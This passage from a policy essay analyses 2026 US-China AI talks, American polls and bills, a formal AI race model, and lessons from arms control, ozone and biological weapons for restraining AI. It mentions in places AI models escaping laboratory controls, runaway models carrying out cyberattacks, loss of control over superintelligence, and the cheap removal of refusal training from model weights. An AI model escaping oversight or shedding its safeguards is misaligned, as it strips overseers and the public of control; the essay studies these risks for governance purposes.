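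Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are critical actors, and they signed the same text as six governments. The Paris Call is an unusual partial success because the companies signed it but the states that could regulate them did not. Fewer companies signed in Paris than at Seoul, where sixteen promised not to develop a model with intolerable risks, and the Paris signatories promised less about what they would refuse to build.

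### One agreement, described twice

The two states that matter most, the United States and China, have dealt with each other separately. Their officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it led to no regular talks. News of a new dialogue emerged in July 2026. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. If each side sees the other's proposals for talks as a sign of weakness, leaders on both sides have a reason not to propose more.

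Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed. The White House list, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both versions include a channel for communicating about incidents.

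The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list of eight outcomes does not include this, and Xinhua calls the technology AI throughout. The dialogue can go ahead under two different names, but the new term could confuse any later talks about restricting superintelligence in the usual sense.

A larger gap is that neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or how much each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. This proposal would probably cover an AI system that attacked a power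 grid but might not cover one that escaped a laboratory's controls without doing damage, although the escape could be the more useful warning.

The channel could help even without a definition. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline, which let leaders talk in an emergency without first agreeing on what counted as one. The hotline reduced the danger of misunderstanding, but the arms race continued for decades. Similarly, a government might call to explain that a runaway model, not its army, had carried out a cyberattack, while still building the model's successor as fast as it could.

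Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One would expect this reluctance from a country that could lose its lead.

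The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw more value in the working-level contacts, which could make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

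### What the November exchange produced

In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what he wanted from the next meeting. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the incident channel as agreed. Sharing tests would be a real advance because each government could then check the other's assurances about a model.

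Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account describes no mechanism for achieving this. Xi also urged wider adoption of AI, telling the APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

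Trump told the same leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then opposed regulation that would stifle it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he meant. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "robust" regulation, which would include strict American laws. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second version fits better with what he and Kratsios had said in September and with the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

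Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise he described is considerably broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

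There are reasons to treat the reported agreement cautiously. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include an agreement on military AI, and that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or that an officer approves a whole campaign. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent spoke, without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the United States had preferred voluntary ones.

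Even a strict version would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to build it. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in overseas data centres. These restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they do not establish a shared norm, because the American government does not apply the same limit to its own companies.

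The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain takes over the group's presidency afterwards, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc. Any agreement would need consensus among the G20's members, which include the United States and China.

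### American voters and Congress

If restraint in AI has not yet reached its tipping point, governments will probably adopt it only under domestic pressure, as they adopted women's suffrage before 1930. American voters may therefore do more to advance restraint than signatures from another twenty foreign governments would.

Americans were already uneasy about AI before the summer's break-ins. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll that year, some 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted it to put speed first. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop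 it.

Those polls are more than a year old, and the later incidents have probably not made people less worried. But respondents can choose safety over speed without giving anything up, so the polls don't show how many would accept a less capable product, a smaller pension or a Chinese lead. They also don't show how many would change their vote over the issue, which politicians need to know.

Voters acted on a related question on 3 November 2026, when they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

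Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who votes against a noisy data center next door has not necessarily accepted that companies should develop AI with more care, and may be content for them to build in the next county. If enough places refuse data centers, companies could run short of computing power and slow down without accepting any norm. The votes may matter more as evidence of public opinion. A legislator who privately wanted to restrain AI companies, but thought it politically dangerous, now has election results from ten states suggesting that opposition to one part of the industry is popular.

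By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main supporter | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
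| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

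Any of the three would turn at least part of the testing norm into law. Companies can't force a rival to follow a voluntary standard, but the rival would have to obey a legal one, at least within the United States. Only the SAFE AI Act includes a power to control the pace of development directly, which goes further than any of the governments' joint statements.

Anthropic had been privately circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it hard for the government to impose the speed limits Anthropic publicly calls for. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough"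 and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

None of the three proposals in Congress had become law by early December, and any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. The SAFE AI Act's supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and either persuade a president who opposes stifling the technology to sign it or win two-thirds votes in both chambers to override his veto. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law early in 2027, it would have little effect until the second half of 2028.

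## How the AI race compares with the earlier cases

AI developers would need a law such as the SAFE AI Act to hold back if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but only good evidence that their rivals are holding back if they are in an assurance game. Which game they are in also affects which of the earlier cases AI most resembles.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

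A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

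se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. If μ is smaller, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by cutting corners even if all its rivals were completely safe.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
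|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

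Information about rivals is dangerous when the race is close. Suppose that all capabilities are public, e is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.5, and it would rather have a 50% chance of success than lose. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

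Evaluators placed inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could reveal how close the two companies are, which this result suggests would be dangerous. But the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities and cannot make agreements. An evaluator who confirmed that a rival was keeping to a limit, without revealing how good its next model was, would reassure the other company with less of this danger. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder.

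The model also supports an argument for racing. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a bigger lead is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. Leads may also be hard to keep. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

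### Who is racing whom

The pressure to race depends partly on what people believe about their rivals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. In the model, such talk could raise e by persuading each side that the other's success would be catastrophic.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke went further in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and its policies aimed to spread existing AI through the economy. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

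Those companies have found the threat useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's later submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

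The evidence about Beijing's intentions is less one-sided than it was in 2025. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes exploring paths to general AI, although Transformer calls the wording cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones. Competition this close gives American companies a reason to hurry whether or not the Chinese government has ordered a race.

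A false belief that there is a race can also start one. After the American AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If fear of each other keeps both governments racing, better information could help them stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Leaders would have to believe that even the winner could lose control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

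Correcting beliefs about China would do less to slow the race between companies. In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth. They may tolerate a six-week pause, but an open-ended slowdown would threaten that growth. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it would have to give up under a limit on automated AI research.

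Developers therefore probably face different games for different norms. A company loses little by testing a model for a few weeks if its rivals do the same, so testing is an assurance game at worst. A company that gave up automated research could lose its place at the frontier, and it might prefer to continue even if every rival had stopped.

### The cases side by side

The table gives scores for eight earlier norms and the four proposed for AI. The scores are rough judgements, and anyone scoring the earlier cases already knows how they ended. "Outsiders" includes those who join and then break the rules.

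| Norm | Clarity | Visible victims | Support of critical actors | Cost of restraint | Ability to detect cheating | Penalties for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | High | Many | Partial | Low for most, high near Russia since 2022 | Good for use, weaker for stockpiles | Mostly shame |
| Autonomous weapons ban | Low until 2026 | Few | Weak | High | Poor | None |
| No nuclear use | High | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Strong | Low in most wars | Near certain | Condemnation, possible retaliation |
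| No nuclear possession | High | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | Very high | Partial | None for existing owners |
| Biological weapons ban | Medium | Few | Strong on paper | Low for most, not in Soviet eyes | Poor | Weak |
| Recombinant DNA limits | High | None | Strong | Low and temporary | Good in open laboratories | Loss of funding from 1976 |
| Ozone protection | High | Few at first | Strong by 1988 | Moderate, then falling | Good | Trade bans |
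| Climate banking | Low | Many, but hard to link to a loan | Strong until late 2024 | Low, then high | Partial | None |
| AI: testing before release | Medium | Hacked companies | Fairly strong | Low | Good for public releases | Some in the EU |
| AI: tools for pacing | Low | Hacked companies | Mixed | Low to build, high to use | Fair for large training runs | None |
| AI: limits on automated research | Low | None clearly linked | Weak | High and rising | Poor | None |
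| AI: ban on superintelligence | Disputed | None | Very weak | Very high | Partial, probably worsening | None |

How much critical actors expected to lose separates the earlier successes from the failures better than the clarity of the norm or the presence of victims. No norm in the table has held among critical actors who thought they would lose a great deal by following it. The ban on nuclear possession is perfectly clear but has not persuaded any nuclear-armed state, and biologists stopped their experiments before anyone had been hurt. Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly since having little to lose often helped to win critical actors' support.

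Testing before release scores "medium" for clarity. It is clear who has to do what, but governments and companies have not agreed on which tests a model must pass. The other AI norms are vaguer because people still disagree about what counts as pacing, automated research or superintelligence.

The break-ins of 2026 gave AI its first well-known victims, but they were companies, and a reader could easily conclude that the culprits needed better safeguards rather than a slower schedule. The harm from superintelligence is still in the future. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also had to warn about harm that hadn't happened yet, but they could expect the first victims to be only some people, whereas the first victims of superintelligence could include everyone.

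OpenAI and Anthropic support testing, and the American government accepts it as a voluntary practice. Many laboratory leaders want tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but the government has not agreed to build them with other countries. Amodei's proposed speed limits on automated research conflict with OpenAI's 2028 target, and no chief executive of a leading laboratory signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence.

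The sacrifices required increase in the same order. Testing takes weeks, and people who build tools for pacing give up little until somebody uses those tools. Limits on automated research require a greater sacrifice as AI does more of the work. A ban on superintelligence would stop several companies from building what they exist to build, and would deny governments whatever military advantage they expect from it.

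Only the testing norm carries much of a penalty for breaking it. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers and restrict their access to the EU market since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. No country punishes others for developing AI too quickly.

### What outsiders could verify

The scores for detection depend on what leaves physical traces. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) divides the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are hard to control because people can copy or steal them. Computing power relies on advanced chips, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the best chips. Inspectors could keep a register of chips from the factory to the data centre and look for training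 runs above an agreed size.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), drawing on Baker and colleagues (2025), explains that a rival would still have to believe two claims: that the AI systems it knows about lack the forbidden abilities or would refuse to use them, and that no other systems exist. To check the first claim, inspectors would need access to models that companies want to keep secret. They would also have to keep checking, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. To check the second, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out a secret data centre.

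A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than a rule about their purpose, but developers can get around it by training on fewer chips for longer or by finding better algorithms. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that in computer vision, the computing power needed to train a given model halves every six months. At that rate, a run that needs 1,000 chips today would need only 16 in three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress will eventually allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A compute limit might therefore restrain developers for years, but probably not permanently.

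Automated research is even harder to detect. Much of it consists of running existing models, which a company can do on the same chips that serve its customers. An outside observer could measure the building's electricity use but could not easily tell whether a model was answering questions or designing its successor. Evaluators working inside the company could find out, but the Chinese government would have to trust an American nonprofit's findings, and no comparable group is known to be working inside Chinese laboratories.

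Technology may help. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce limits themselves, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take several years to develop. Another proposal would allow a large training run to start only if both the United States and China enter a key. Each side would need to understand the mechanism well enough to trust it, but that knowledge could also help that side cheat.

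Governments also have to detect cheating in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a government will ask how long cheating could go unnoticed, how quickly the cheater could gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could stop the cheater before then. A nuclear power still had its own deterrent if it discovered a few extra enemy warheads, but a government might discover a rival's secret superintelligence too late to respond.

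### Lessons from arms control

This danger weakens the usual argument for cooperation between rivals. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can deter the other from cheating by threatening to retaliate in the next round. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that with very advanced AI, a single violation might make retaliation impossible.

Forms of governance differ in who enforces the rules and in whether the rules apply to developing a technology, spreading it or using it. Professional norms can work when the main problem is coordination. They are too weak when someone who breaks them stands to gain great wealth or power, as in AI, so the biologists' moratorium is a poor guide to the AI race. A 2017 conference on AI, held at Asilomar in imitation of the biologists, produced a list of principles but no concrete measures.

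Emery-Xu and colleagues find only one multilateral approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies. A few leading states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and stop others from getting it, as they did with nuclear weapons. This appeals to the leading states because it protects their position. But in AI, it would leave the United States and China free to race each other.

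They found no treaty under which the major powers had clearly agreed to stop developing an important weapon without having another to use instead. States gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones. The United States accepted limits on missile defence while it worked badly, and left the treaty when the technology began to look viable. The finding is important but partly a matter of definition, because an analyst can nearly always identify a substitute after a state has given something up.

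Their alternative is an international monopoly, a single body that would control the most advanced AI. American officials proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but the proposal failed. A monopoly would need less intrusive inspection than a system of limits on many developers, but governments would have to trust the body that ran it. Limits could keep several competitors close together by holding everyone at the same level, and in the race model, developers gain most from cutting corners when they are close.

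Other scholars take more encouragement from nuclear history. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas about arms control for military AI. Maas argues that institutions can strengthen a norm against dangerous technology and that networks of experts can help design it. McNamara adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, which may distort their advice. He also recommends the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to match it. Bush and Gorbachev did something like this in 1991. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, neither offered its pause as a concession for the other to match.

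A leading state could also try to make its lead less frightening. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their "restraint" differs from a norm of restraint in AI development because the United States would still build the technology. But if the reassurance worked, it would lower e in the race model. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the model's chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

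Promises of restraint in the AI race are hard to make credible. Breaking a public promise damages a country's reputation, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer care. Backing the promise with a sacrifice doesn't help much either, because an aggressive state would gladly make one to prevent an attack while it finished building its AI. A company's pause has the same problem, because once it ends, the company has already made its sacrifice and is free to race again.

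Patell and Guest see more promise in a country giving up something it can recover only by keeping its word. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to this now, that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that a sufficiently powerful country might take them back. More modest steps, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes, might still help if rivals are unsure whether AI will be decisive.

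### Which cases AI resembles

Someone who expects restraint to succeed can point to ozone. A few companies build most of the leading models, as a few companies made most CFCs, so a norm needs the support of only a few critical actors. Several of those companies have asked for rules that would bind their competitors, as DuPont did. Governments can count the chips these companies depend on and close markets to them. Companies are also easier to punish than states because they cannot ignore the courts of the countries where they do business. If no one could control superintelligence, every government has a selfish reason to stop it, just as the United States had a reason to protect the ozone layer whatever other countries did.

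The opposing argument starts with DuPont, which could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI company has nothing to sell in place of more capable AI that would be worth as much. Governments expect AI to bring military power, as they do with autonomous weapons, and the United States has resisted binding international rules on both. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then violated it for two decades, and algorithms are easier to hide than anthrax factories. Biologists paused their research before their field had products, while AI already supports some of the most valuable companies in the world. AI companies have also weakened their written promises when competition grew, much as the banks left their alliance when membership became a burden.

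The first argument is convincing for testing before release, which is cheap, visible and already popular with critical actors. It is weaker for the other three norms. The chips give supporters of those norms an advantage, but they still lack a substitute, a penalty for outsiders and the American government's consent.

Much depends on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as a weapon or as a danger to whoever builds it. The discouraging precedents that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite mostly involve weapons that states could control. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because they could infect his own troops, and a superintelligence that might act against its makers should be even less attractive. But Soviet leaders knew as much about germs as Nixon did, and they expanded their programme.
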